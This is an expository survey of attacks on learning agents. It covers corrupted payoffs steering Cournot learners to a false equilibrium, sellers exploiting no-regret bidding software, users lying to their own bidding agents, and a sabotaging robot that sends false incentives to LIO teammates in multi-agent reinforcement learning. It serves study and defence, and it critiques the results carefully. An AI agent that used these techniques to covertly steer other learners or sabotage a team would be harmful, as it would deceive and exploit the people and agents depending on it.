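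Once outputs settle at 3 and 4.5, the correction is zero. If firm 1 tries 3.1 units, the attacker subtracts only 0.15 from its profit. The amount the attacker changes per round therefore shrinks as the firms learn, much as it did in the attacks on single learners, where the attacker left the target's reward unchanged. An auditor who checked firm 1's books after the market settled would find almost nothing false.

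### How far and at what cost

Yao and colleagues' main theorem applies to any learning method whose distance from equilibrium, raised to some power *p*, shrinks on average at least as fast as $t^{-p\alpha}$ for some α > 0. With *p* = 2, α is 1/4 for MD-SCB and 1/6 for MAMD. The players may use different algorithms, as long as their joint play converges.

The size of the shift must stay below β/*L*, where *L* measures how much the curvature of the victim's payoff changes as the players change their actions. This ensures that the corrupted game is still strongly monotone. The players then converge to a new equilibrium $\tilde x^*$, and

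$$\lVert\tilde x^*-x^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sup\rho(H)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t|\ \le\ C_0\,T^{\,1-\frac{p\alpha}{p+1}}$$

Here $x^*$ is the original equilibrium and $c_t$ is the correction in round *t*. The matrix *H* describes how each player's marginal payoff changes with each player's action, and ρ(*H*) is the largest factor by which *H* can stretch a change in the actions. The supremum is over the line between the two equilibria. In the duopoly, β is 1 and ρ(*H*) is 3, so a shift of 0.75 must move the equilibrium by at least 0.25. The shift moves the equilibrium by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, which is more than four times the theorem's lower bound.

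With *p* = 2, the cost grows no faster than $T^{5/6}$ against MD-SCB and $T^{8/9}$ against MAMD. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 100,000 and about 215,000 after a million rounds. A remark in the paper has *p* + α in the exponent's denominator instead of *p* + 1, which would give lower costs, but the proof supports *p* + 1. The proof separates rounds when play is close to the new equilibrium from the rare rounds when it is far away, and balancing the two gives *p* + 1.

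A more direct calculation, which Yao and colleagues don't make, gives a smaller total correction than either version. Their proof shows that each correction is at most a constant times the distance from the new equilibrium. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$. Summing over the rounds gives a total correction of order $T^{1-\alpha}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ against MD-SCB and $T^{5/6}$ against MAMD.

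By any of these calculations, the attack costs less against a faster learner, because the attacker has to pay only until the firms reach the false equilibrium, and faster learners reach it sooner.

### More firms, and contests for a prize

In a Cournot market, corrupting one firm's payoffs is no less effective against that firm when the market is large, but it barely affects any single rival or the price. Yao and colleagues take a weaker guarantee as a sign that the whole effect fades, because the guaranteed movement of the equilibrium shrinks like 1/*n* with *n* firms. In the exact solution, if every firm can still choose its shifted best output, the victim's output falls by 2*n*δ/(*n* + 1) and each rival's rises by 2δ/(*n* + 1). With δ = 0.5, the victim cuts its output by 0.91 in a market of ten firms and each rival adds 0.09. In a market of a hundred firms, the victim cuts 0.99 and each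 rival adds 0.01.

In a Tullock contest, such as lobbying for a contract, players spend effort to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. These contests are harder to manipulate by this method because the curvature of one player's payoff depends on how much effort the others spend, so shifting that player's payoff curve sideways can stop the game from being strongly monotone. In Cournot competition the curvature is constant, so *L* is zero and the theorem allows a shift of any size. In a Tullock contest, *L* may grow like √*n*, in which case the attacker must use smaller shifts as the number of players increases.

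The paper gives two estimates of β for these contests. One implies a guaranteed movement of order $n^{-3/2}$ and the other $n^{-5/2}$. With 100 players, the movement is of order 1/1,000 or 1/100,000, compared with 1/100 in a Cournot market. An attacker might still achieve a larger shift, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learners would still converge.

### Slower learners tolerate more corruption

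A designer can make MD-SCB more robust by having its learning rate, the size of its adjustments, shrink faster than the usual $t^{-1/2}$. False payoffs then have less influence, but so do true ones. Yao and colleagues proved that MD-SCB still converges to the original equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than $T^{1-\alpha}$, whichever players the attacker targets. Their attack succeeds with total corruption of order $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$. The table shows what these formulas give after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

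| Learning rate | Squared distance from equilibrium without an attack | Corruption it tolerates | Proved cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-0.5}$ | 0.001 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| $t^{-0.7}$ | 0.016 | 126,000 | 251,000 |
| $t^{-0.9}$ | 0.25 | 501,000 | 631,000 |

Yao and colleagues leave open whether a better attack or a more robust algorithm could close the gap between the last two columns. The direct calculation of the attack's total corruption appears to close it, because it gives $T^{1-\alpha}$, the same order that MD-SCB can tolerate. If so, no algorithm with the same convergence rate could tolerate a higher order of corruption, and no attack could reliably succeed with a lower order.

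The designer needs an estimate of the total corruption to choose the learning rate, just as the learner in the previous section needed an estimate of the share of its logs that were false. If total corruption grows like $T^\rho$, with ρ at least 1/4, the best learning rate gives a squared distance of order $T^{-2(1-\rho)/3}$. For ρ = 0.9, that is about 0.4 after a million rounds, 400 times the squared distance with no attack and no precaution. The firms would still reach the right equilibrium eventually, but the market might change long before then.

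An attacker needs even less corruption to slow the learners down than to move their equilibrium. Against MD-SCB, for example, it could corrupt payoffs for the first 1,000 of a million rounds and then stop. This would take a total corruption of about 316, ignoring constants, and would add an error of the same order as the algorithm normally accumulates over the whole run. At its usual learning rate, MD-SCB is guaranteed to keep its full speed only if total corruption grows no faster than about $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 after a million rounds.

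For attacks that move the equilibrium, the theory doesn't show a trade-off between speed and tolerance in MAMD. At its fastest setting, MAMD tolerates total corruption of any order below $T^{2/3}$. The newer algorithm, MD-SCB, has a stronger guarantee even when a designer slows it to the same speed, with a proved tolerance of $T^{5/6}$.

Other guarantees cover different kinds of corruption. The algorithm in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) still reaches a Nash equilibrium if players deviate from its prescribed actions, as long as their total deviation is finite. For two-player games, *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) shows that false payoffs raise the bound on regret only by the square root of their total. But this regret is calculated from the false payoffs, so a firm can have low regret while following the attacker's curve exactly.

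### Simulated markets

Yao and colleagues tested the attack in Cournot markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms. The price margin was 9 minus 0.05 times total output, and each firm could make between 0 and 50 units. In equilibrium, each firm makes 16.4 units in the 10-firm market, 3.5 in the 50-firm market and 1.8 in the 100-firm market. The attacker corrupted only firm 1's payoffs, with a shift of 10. The results are averages over 20 runs of at least 17,500 rounds.

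Without the attack, the firms kept getting closer to the equilibrium, but under attack their distance from it levelled off in all three markets. The attack needed the least corruption against the fastest setting of MD-SCB, as the theory predicts, and the same was true of MAMD. Results were similar when firms had different unit costs.

The attacker's total cost grew sublinearly, but it wasn't small. The chart of total costs for ten firms runs up to 400,000, which suggests that attacking the slowest learners cost more than 20 per round, while a firm in that market earns only about 13.4 per round in equilibrium.

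A shift of 10 is also too large for these markets. With ten firms, the exact formula would put firm 1's output at −1.8, down from 16.4, but output can't be negative, so it stops at zero. Firm 1 therefore can't reach the output that would maximize its corrupted profit, and the attacker has to keep subtracting about 1 from its profit in every round, or about 8 with 50 firms. The theorem's sublinear cost depends on the victim being able to choose its shifted best output. The floor at zero may also explain why Yao and colleagues saw smaller movements in larger markets, where each firm produces less to begin with and firm 1's output has less room to fall.

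An appendix describes the same experiment with a shift of −10, which makes firm 1 produce more. Yao and colleagues report that the attack lowered total welfare in the ten-firm market. If welfare means the firms' combined profits, the exact solution also shows a fall, from about 134 to 120 per round. But firm 1's own profit rises from 13.4 to 25.1, while the profit of each other firm falls to 10.6.

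### Corrupting several firms

An attacker who can corrupt only one firm's payoffs has little control over the direction in which the market's outputs move. In the Cournot model, every rival's output moves in the opposite direction to the victim's, by 1/*n* as much. If the attacker can corrupt every firm's payoffs, it can move the outputs in any direction, and the corruption needed for each firm is still sublinear.

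In the duopoly, a shift of 1.5 for both firms lowers both outputs from 4 to 3. Each firm's profit then rises from 16 to 18, half the monopoly profit. The firms would behave like a cartel without communicating or intending to collude, and once their outputs had settled, their recorded profits would be accurate. Customers would pay a higher price.

Moving all firms' outputs in the same direction gets harder as the number of firms grows, because each firm's true incentive to expand increases when the others cut back. With ten firms, lowering every output by one unit requires a shift of 5.5 for each firm.

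### What the attacker must know and see

The attacker must know the victim's whole payoff function, which in a Cournot market means knowing the demand curve and the victim's costs. It doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn the victim's payoff function by watching play, but leave this to future work. A mistake could put the false curve's peak slightly above or below the true curve, and the attacker would then have to make a correction in every round, however well the firms have learned.

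The attacker must also see the players' actions before it corrupts the victim's payoff. This is essential against algorithms such as MD-SCB, which learn by randomly nudging their actions. If the attacker had to choose its correction before the victim chose a nudge, it would add the same amount whether the nudge went up or down. Over many rounds, these corrections would cancel out in the victim's estimate of which direction raises its payoff, so they would add noise without moving the equilibrium. A victim that could hide its exact action until its payoff arrived would therefore be much harder to steer.

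The attack relies on the learners converging, because the corrections shrink as the learners approach the new equilibrium. If demand kept changing, the firms would always lag behind the equilibrium and the attacker would have to keep making corrections. Many games also have more than one equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't cover them. On the narrow road, corrupting one driver's payoffs might move both drivers to the other side or have no effect, depending on what they had learned before.

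A real firm might notice the attack with simple arithmetic. If firm 1 makes 4 units at a margin of 3.5, its profit should be 14, but the table shows it sees 12.5. The attack works only if nobody checks the profit figure the firm's learning software receives against prices and sales.

### Steering a rival with true payoffs

A rival can sometimes move the market in the same way without altering any payoffs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who learn by randomly nudging their actions. One of them, the deceiver, gets a noisy signal of the other's nudge before acting and adds a multiple of it to its own nudge. In a Cournot market, the deceiver would increase its output slightly whenever the victim tried increasing its own, so the victim would find expansion less profitable than against a rival that kept its output fixed.

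In the duopoly, suppose firm 2 copies half of each of firm 1's nudges. Firm 1 then estimates its marginal profit as $12-2.5x_1-x_2$ instead of $12-2x_1-x_2$. The firms settle at 3 and 4.5, as they would with the false profit curve shifted by 0.75, but here every profit firm 1 sees is real.

Tang and colleagues proved that play converges close to such a shifted equilibrium at the same rate as without deception, if the copying isn't too strong. They simulated two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver intercepted a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and lowered its own long-run cost by about 1.15. The attack failed if the signal arrived one round late, or if the victim randomly reversed its nudge or drew a new one after the leak. The last two defences wouldn't stop Yao and colleagues' attacker, who sees the action the victim actually takes.

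This line of work began with *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024), which also used a duopoly as an example. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extended it to any number of firms that compete on price. A deceived firm may misjudge how attractive its competitors' products are and so set the wrong price.

One player can also disrupt a group without any leaked information. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) consider algorithms that maximise the players' total payoff under bandit feedback. In one example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.5 if they cooperate. If one player always cooperates, the other learns to defect because that gives it 0.8, and the cooperator gets nothing. Shah and Marden prove that no algorithm of this kind can withstand a player who never changes its action,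 or one who acts at random, in every game where the players' payoffs are suitably connected.

A self-interested player can do better by keeping the group's algorithm and changing one of its parameters. In the algorithm Shah and Marden examine, each player has a parameter between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly its payoff affects its willingness to settle on an action. If one player uses 1 and the others use 0.1, the group learns to maximise a total in which that player's payoff counts ten times as much as anyone else's.

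## Auctions against bidding agents that learn

A seller can change what a bidding program learns without falsifying anything, because the program's payoff depends on the price, which the seller sets. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller gains by changing its terms from round to round when the buyer is a no-regret learner. They found that the seller can take nearly the full value of the purchases to the buyer against many common learners.

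### Free at first, then too dear

In their running example, the seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The seller knows these chances but not the value in any given round. With a fixed price *p*, its best average revenue is

$$\max_p\; p\cdot\Pr[v\ge p]$$

where *v* is the buyer's value. A price of 1/4 sells in every round, a price of 1/2 in half of them and a price of 1 in a quarter, so each earns 1/4 per round. This maximum is the Myerson revenue, named after the economist Roger Myerson, and it is the most a seller can expect from a single sale to a rational buyer. The item's average value is 1/2, so a fixed price captures only half of it.

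The buyer runs a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each value. Each copy is mean-based, which means that it rarely picks an action whose record over the whole past is clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total payoff that action *i* would have earned in the first *t* of *T* rounds. A learner is mean-based if, for some γ that goes to zero as *T* grows,

$$\sigma_{i,t}<\sigma_{j,t}-\gamma T\ \Longrightarrow\ \Pr[\text{action } i\text{ in round } t]\le\gamma$$

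Common versions of EXP3 fit this definition. So does multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each action according to its past payoffs.

The seller accepts either a bid of 0, which costs nothing and never wins, or a bid of 1, which always wins. Over 1,200 rounds, the winner pays nothing in the first 600 and 1 in each of the last 600. All three copies learn to bid 1 while the item is free, and they keep bidding it until their losses have used up their earlier gains.

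| Buyer's value | Gain per free round | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Stops buying after round | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never | 150 |

The seller earns 400, compared with 300 at the best fixed price, yet the buyer's no-regret guarantee holds. With a value of 1/2, the buyer ends with a total payoff of zero, the same as if it had bid 0 throughout. It would have earned much more by bidding 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, but regret is measured only against single bids repeated for the whole run.

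Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer who keeps overpaying looks irrational. They argue that it looks that way only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are temporary or permanent.

With more options, the seller can collect almost the full 600 by offering a series of bids. Each bid wins nothing at first, then wins the item for free for a while, and then wins it at a price of 1 for the rest of the run. Each bid becomes free at about the time the previous one starts to charge. At that point, a buyer with value *v* has a record on the old bid of *v* times the length of the free period. Each round the buyer pays 1, that record falls by 1 − *v* and the new bid's record rises by *v*, so the gap closes by 1. The buyer therefore pays for about a share *v* of the new bid's free period before switching to it. A buyer with a value of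 1/4 pays 1 about a quarter of the time, and one with a value of 1/2 pays it about half of the time.

The average price thus matches the buyer's value, and the seller doesn't need to know the values or their probabilities. By the formula in the proof, 22 such options guarantee the seller 80% of the full value over a long run, and 59 guarantee 90%.

Like the payer who steers learners with payments, this seller spends money first, but the seller gets it back. The seller can't earn more than the buyer's full value, because a no-regret buyer does at least about as well as it would by always bidding 0. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023), the limit for several buyers is the expected highest value among them.

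### Buyers who never overbid

These schemes work only if a buyer who values the item at 1/4 is willing to bid 1. Bidding above one's value never helps in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, or in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next highest bid, so a well-designed program could rule out such bids.

The seller can still beat the fixed price by lowering its reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts. Suppose the reserve is 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and 1/4 afterwards, and the buyer pays what it bids. With a value of 1/4, the buyer purchases only in the last 800 rounds. With a value of 1/2, it pays 1/2 at first and then switches to 1/4. (A real seller would charge slightly less than 1/2, because the buyer otherwise gains nothing from those early purchases.)

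When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end. If its value had been 1 in every round, bidding 1/2 would have earned it 200 by round 400. From then on, bidding 1/4 earns only 1/4 more per round than bidding 1/2, so the lower bid needs all 800 remaining rounds to catch up. The seller earns 350 in total.

Braverman and colleagues proved that no selling strategy beats falling reserves against mean-based buyers who never overbid. The gain over a fixed price has no upper limit, but it can grow slowly as the range of values widens. In one family of examples with values between 1 and *H*, the best fixed price earns 1, falling reserves earn on the order of ln ln *H*, and the full value is about ln *H*. For *H* = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, these amounts are 1, 2.6 and 13.8.

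### Learning rules that limit the manipulator

The same paper describes a defence in which each copy of the learner gets extra actions that imitate the copies for lower values. In the 1,200-round example, the copy for 1/4 stops buying after round 800. From then on, imitating it costs nothing, while bidding 1 at a value of 1/2 loses 1/2 per round. The copy for 1/2 therefore also stops soon after round 800, and the seller's revenue from it falls from 150 to about 50. This brings total revenue back to 300, the same as with a fixed price.

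In general, this buyer has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower. That is nearly the condition for a truthful auction, in which no buyer gains by claiming a different value, and truthful auctions can't earn more than the Myerson revenue. If the underlying algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the seller's total revenue above the Myerson level is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, so the average excess per round goes to zero.

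*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the question from auctions to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by announcing a strategy and letting the other player choose its best reply. Under a mild assumption about the game, a manipulator can get at least roughly this value against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, the manipulator can sometimes get more.

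In their example, the manipulator picks the row and its payoff is listed first. The 0.01 replaces a number that shrinks to zero in the original.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator earns at most 0 by announcing a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses.

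Suppose instead that the manipulator plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The learner chooses Left at first and has earned 5 from it by round 500. Five rounds of Bottom cancel this gain, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is 0. Middle would be the best reply to Bottom, but its total is −500 at the halfway point and needs the whole second half to recover. The manipulator therefore gets 2 in each of about 495 rounds, an average of almost 1 per round over all 1,000.

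The learner ends with no regret, because no single column would have earned more than 0 overall. A stricter measure, swap regret, exposes the mistake:

$$\text{SwapRegret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\pi(x_t))-u_t(x_t)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the learner's action in round *t*, $u_t$ gives the payoff of each action in that round, and π is a rule that replaces every use of one action with another. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 1 more in each of the 495 rounds. A learner whose swap regret grows sublinearly would have moved to Middle and left the manipulator with −2 per round.

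Deng and colleagues proved that no manipulator can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), a manipulator facing such a learner can do no better in the long run than to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for every learner without it, there is a game in which a manipulator can exploit that learner.

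The protection may take a long time to arrive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the manipulator's average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly. A player may also have reason to give up no-swap-regret learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that if the opponent keeps using a no-swap-regret algorithm, the player can secure its own Stackelberg value by acting as the leader. Two users who both adopt such algorithms are therefore in a stable arrangement only if each already earns about its own Stackelberg value.

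Low swap regret between bids doesn't protect a buyer whose value varies. Each copy in the 1,200-round example had only two bids, and Deng and colleagues proved that a no-regret learner with two actions also has no swap regret. The seller still earned 400 instead of 300. To be protected, the buyer also has to compare its behaviour at one value with its behaviour at another, as in Braverman and colleagues' defence.

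### Simpler defences for auctions

Recent work looks for ordinary algorithms that provide the same protection. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) defines a bidding algorithm as strategically robust if the seller's average revenue ends up no higher than in the best single-sale auction. The buyer doesn't need to randomise its bidding strategy to achieve this, because the seller can't see the buyer's value when setting the reserve price.

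Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, proved that gradient ascent, a standard method that makes repeated small improvements, is robust if the buyer describes its strategy in a suitable way. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, showed that this robustness comes mainly from the description, because any no-regret algorithm that uses it becomes robust, including multiplicative weights, which sellers can exploit in its usual form.

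The learning buyer chooses how often to make each bid and always assigns higher bids to higher values. If the possible bids are 0 and 1, the buyer chooses only the share of its values at which it bids 1, such as the top half. After each round, it checks whether a slightly larger share would have increased its payoff. The result depends on the lowest value at which it currently bids 1.

In the 1,200-round example, multiplicative weights would soon bid 1 at every value during the free rounds. The marginal value is then 1/4, so the cumulative advantage of bidding 1 grows by only 1/4 per round and shrinks by 3/4 per round once the price is 1. For every value below 1, the advantage disappears at about round 800, and the seller's revenue is again about 300. The ordinary version failed because its copy for value 1/2 accumulated a larger advantage for bidding 1, which took longer to disappear.

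Zhao's proof compares each round with a truthful auction, which can't earn the seller more than Myerson's optimum. The bidders' total regret limits how much more the seller can earn than in those truthful auctions. With one buyer, 100 possible bids and a million rounds, the limit on this extra revenue is about 2,100, ignoring constants, compared with 32,000 for a bound of order $T^{3/4}$.

The result holds even if the seller changes the auction's format every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. It also requires that every bidder use the method and learn the format and all the bids after every round.

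A learner can be exploitable in principle but hard to exploit. According to Zhao's survey of earlier work, finding a nearly optimal manipulation of multiplicative weights in general games is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every game.

### Users who lie to their own agents

Advertisers often use a website to enter what a click is worth to them, and an agent then bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat this as a game between the advertisers. Each advertiser chooses what value to report to its own agent, and its payoff depends on its true value and on how the agents end up playing. They call the game manipulation-free if no advertiser can gain by lying when all the others tell the truth.

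Telling a bidding agent the truth may not be best, even though the agent optimises for whatever number it receives. The other agents learn from how this agent plays, so a false report can change their behaviour too.

In a second-price auction, a person who bids directly has no reason to bid anything but their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), shows that people can have a reason to misreport their value when agents using multiplicative weights bid for them. Suppose one agent has a reported value of 1 and the other 0.5. The first soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The second agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so it stops learning to favor some bids over others, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays the loser's bid, which averaged about 0.27 in their simulation.

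Now suppose the first user's true value is only 0.4. If they report it honestly, they lose to the rival's 0.5, but if they report 1, they win at an average price of 0.27.

| Auction | User reports 0.4 (the truth) | User reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Loses, payoff 0 | Wins at about 0.27, payoff about 0.13 |
| **First-price** | Loses, payoff 0 | Wins at about 0.5, payoff about −0.1 |

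The item then goes to the user who values it less. A higher report lowers the price further, because the user's agent makes fewer low bids in the early rounds and the rival's agent has fewer early wins from which to learn to bid high. But the user can lose money if the rival exaggerates too, because the price is at least about half of the lower report. A user with a value of 0.4 would lose money against a report somewhat below 0.8. The game between users has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan found no natural way to predict which one the users would reach or what the auctioneer would earn.

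In a first-price auction, the losing agent pushes the price up to about its own reported value. The users therefore effectively face a second-price auction, and neither gains by misreporting their value. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for mean-based agents, provided that the agents' play converges. It did converge in their simulations, though very slowly when both users had the same value. Other no-regret algorithms could settle into patterns with much lower prices.

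The second-price anomaly also depends on how the agents start. Earlier work found that agents learn to bid their values if they all bid at random for long enough first. The weaker agent then wins often enough to learn that higher bids are profitable.

Search pages sell several advertising slots at once, which gives users more room to manipulate. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two slots, where the lower slot attracts half as many clicks. The two users each value a click at 1. If both report truthfully, the auctioneer gets 31% of the total value. In equilibrium, one user reports as high a value as possible, the other reports 0.54, and the auctioneer's share falls to 11%. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved the formula that gives these figures, but it matches their simulations.

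A lie works because it commits the agent to a strategy that the other agents then learn to accommodate, much like a Stackelberg leader's announcement. Even a player with a dominant action can gain this way, and so can a firm in the duopoly from the previous section, by understating its unit cost to its own software. But if each firm chooses its best lie given the other's, each understates its cost by 2.4 and earns only 11.5 instead of 16. In variants of matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can gain by lying alone, but in equilibrium both earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest.

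### How real bidders compare

The main field evidence comes from Microsoft's search advertising. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) used a no-regret assumption to infer from advertisers' bids what a click was worth to them. According to Braverman and colleagues' summary, most bidders' behaviour was consistent with low regret for some value per click. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) fitted learning rules to data from the same marketplace. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of standard time-series methods, and more accurate when conditions shifted.

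This supports the idea that advertisers learn, but it doesn't show that sellers could exploit them. The test is lenient, because the researchers infer each bidder's value from the same bids they are testing. Low regret is also compatible with the robust algorithms above, and with software that gives less weight to old data. The seller's scheme depends on the buyer's software having a long memory. If the buyer in the 1,200-round example restarted its software after the 600 free rounds, it would soon stop buying except when its value was 1. The seller would earn about 150, half of what a fixed price would have earned.

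There is less evidence on what sellers do. Search engines generally don't publish how they set reserve prices. Braverman and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that reserves change over time even in auctions with a single bidder. If so, a seller could use falling reserves, but this evidence doesn't show that any seller has.

Kolumbus and Nisan expect the revenue losses from second-price auctions to be smaller in real markets, where many advertisers compete and their values vary, but they doubt that the losses are negligible. They also note that the auction platform often supplies the bidding agent. An advertiser who uses such an agent has to trust that the learning rule the platform chose serves the advertiser and not the platform.

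## False incentives among cooperating robots

Most of the manipulators described so far had to gain access to an agent's payoffs before changing them. Some designs deliberately give every agent this access so that they can persuade one another to cooperate. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential method of this kind, called Learning to Incentivize Others or Learned Incentive Optimization (LIO).

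The Escape Room task shows why agents might need to reward one another. Each agent can stay where it is, go to a lever or go to a door. If enough agents pull the lever, an agent at the door gains 10 and the episode ends. An agent loses 1 if it pulls the lever, or if it moves when too few agents pull it. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps. The best possible total is 9 (10 − 1) with two agents, one of them on the lever, and 8 (10 − 2) with three agents, two of them on the lever. But an agent only loses by pulling the lever, so ordinary learners either stay where they are or all go to the door.

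### How agents learn to pay one another

Under LIO, agent *j*'s payoff in each step is

$$r_j=r_j^{\text{env}}+\sum_{i\neq j} r_{i\to j}$$

where $r_j^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward and $r_{i\to j}$ is the incentive that agent *i* sends to agent *j*. An incentive of more than 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile, and an agent that gains 10 at the door can easily afford it.

The giver has to learn which incentives work, which is hard for an ordinary learner because an incentive changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually over several episodes. LIO therefore learns in two stages. The agents play one episode, and each recipient updates its policy using everything it received. After a second episode, each giver adjusts its incentives to raise its own environment reward from that episode, minus a penalty for the incentives it gave. To do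 this, the giver needs a model of how each recipient learns. In 20 runs of each version, groups of LIO agents came close to the best totals of 9 and 8.

Yang and colleagues also analyzed a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. If one player gives the other a reward of *c* for cooperating and *d* for defecting, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to *c* − *d* − 1, so only the difference between the two incentives matters. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents raise *c* and lower *d* until both cooperate.

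The incentive channel can produce unequal results even without an attacker. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could use the door, the other agent kept pulling the lever even though its incentives were, on average, smaller than the penalty for pulling. It had learned to pull early, when the incentives were high enough, and by the time they fell it was exploring too little to discover that not pulling was better. LIO agents can't refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from exploiting others this way.

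### One robot abuses the channel

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PIMbot*, studied a robot that deliberately abuses the channel, extending an earlier paper of the same name by Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023). The attacker is an ordinary member of a team of two to four robots. The researchers ran 10 tests each of Escape Room, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and used simulated wheeled robots for Escape Room.

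Some of the attacker's tactics change payoffs and others don't.

| Tactic | Whose payoffs it changes | Result in Escape Room with LIO robots |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone a false incentive of 50 | The other robots' | Almost no successes by the end of training |
| Ignore incentives received but keep sending them | Only the attacker's own | The team learns faster, and the attacker earns the most |
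| Do nothing | Nobody's, under the rules of the game | The team fails if it needs every robot |
| Learn to minimise its own reward | Only the attacker's own | The team fails if it needs every robot |

### False incentives

The attacker sent an incentive of 50 because no action in Escape Room earns that much. The team had some successes during the first 1,800 episodes, while the robots were still exploring, and then almost none. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the incentive, which they say outweighs everything else, so the other robots stop exploring and their policies stop changing. But if their policies had stopped changing early, the robots would probably have kept the mixed behaviour of those first episodes and still succeeded occasionally.

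The rules of the task suggest another cause. The attacker adds 50 to the victim's payoff at every step, so a longer episode gives a larger total. In the two-robot version, a victim that pulls the lever at once gets 50 − 1 = 49 and the episode ends, while one that stays put for all five steps gets 250. A robot that learned perfectly from these payoffs would learn never to open the door.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the size of a constant incentive shouldn't matter on average. If the attacker sends 50 for either action, the difference between the incentives for cooperating and defecting, *c* − *d*, is zero, and the recipient drifts towards defection as it would if the attacker withheld the incentive to cooperate. Very large rewards may also make learning more erratic.

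### Ignoring what others send

An attacker that ignores incentives can't be induced to pull the lever, so it predictably earned more than its teammates. Unexpectedly, the team also learned sooner. With four robots and two needed on the lever, the team reached the best total after 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000. With two robots, it took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000.

Li and colleagues attribute this to stability. Ordinary LIO agents keep adjusting to one another's changing incentives, whereas a robot that ignores those incentives gives the others fixed behavior to adapt to. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also report that the effect was consistent in tasks with enough spare robots, yet the larger gain came in the two-robot task, which has no spare robots. In the prisoner's dilemma, the attacker reached its maximum reward, which it can get only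 by defecting while its partner cooperates.

One-way communication can do more harm when agents rely on one another for information. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies agents that see only their own rewards and estimate the team's average reward by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. Suppose three agents start with estimates of 0, 0 and 9. If they all average honestly with equal weights, they all reach 3. If the third agent ignores the others but keeps sending 9, the other two move closer to 9 each time they average. The paper proves that in such a network, under standard technical assumptions, all the other agents end up maximising the attacker's objective instead of the team's.

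### Refusing to act

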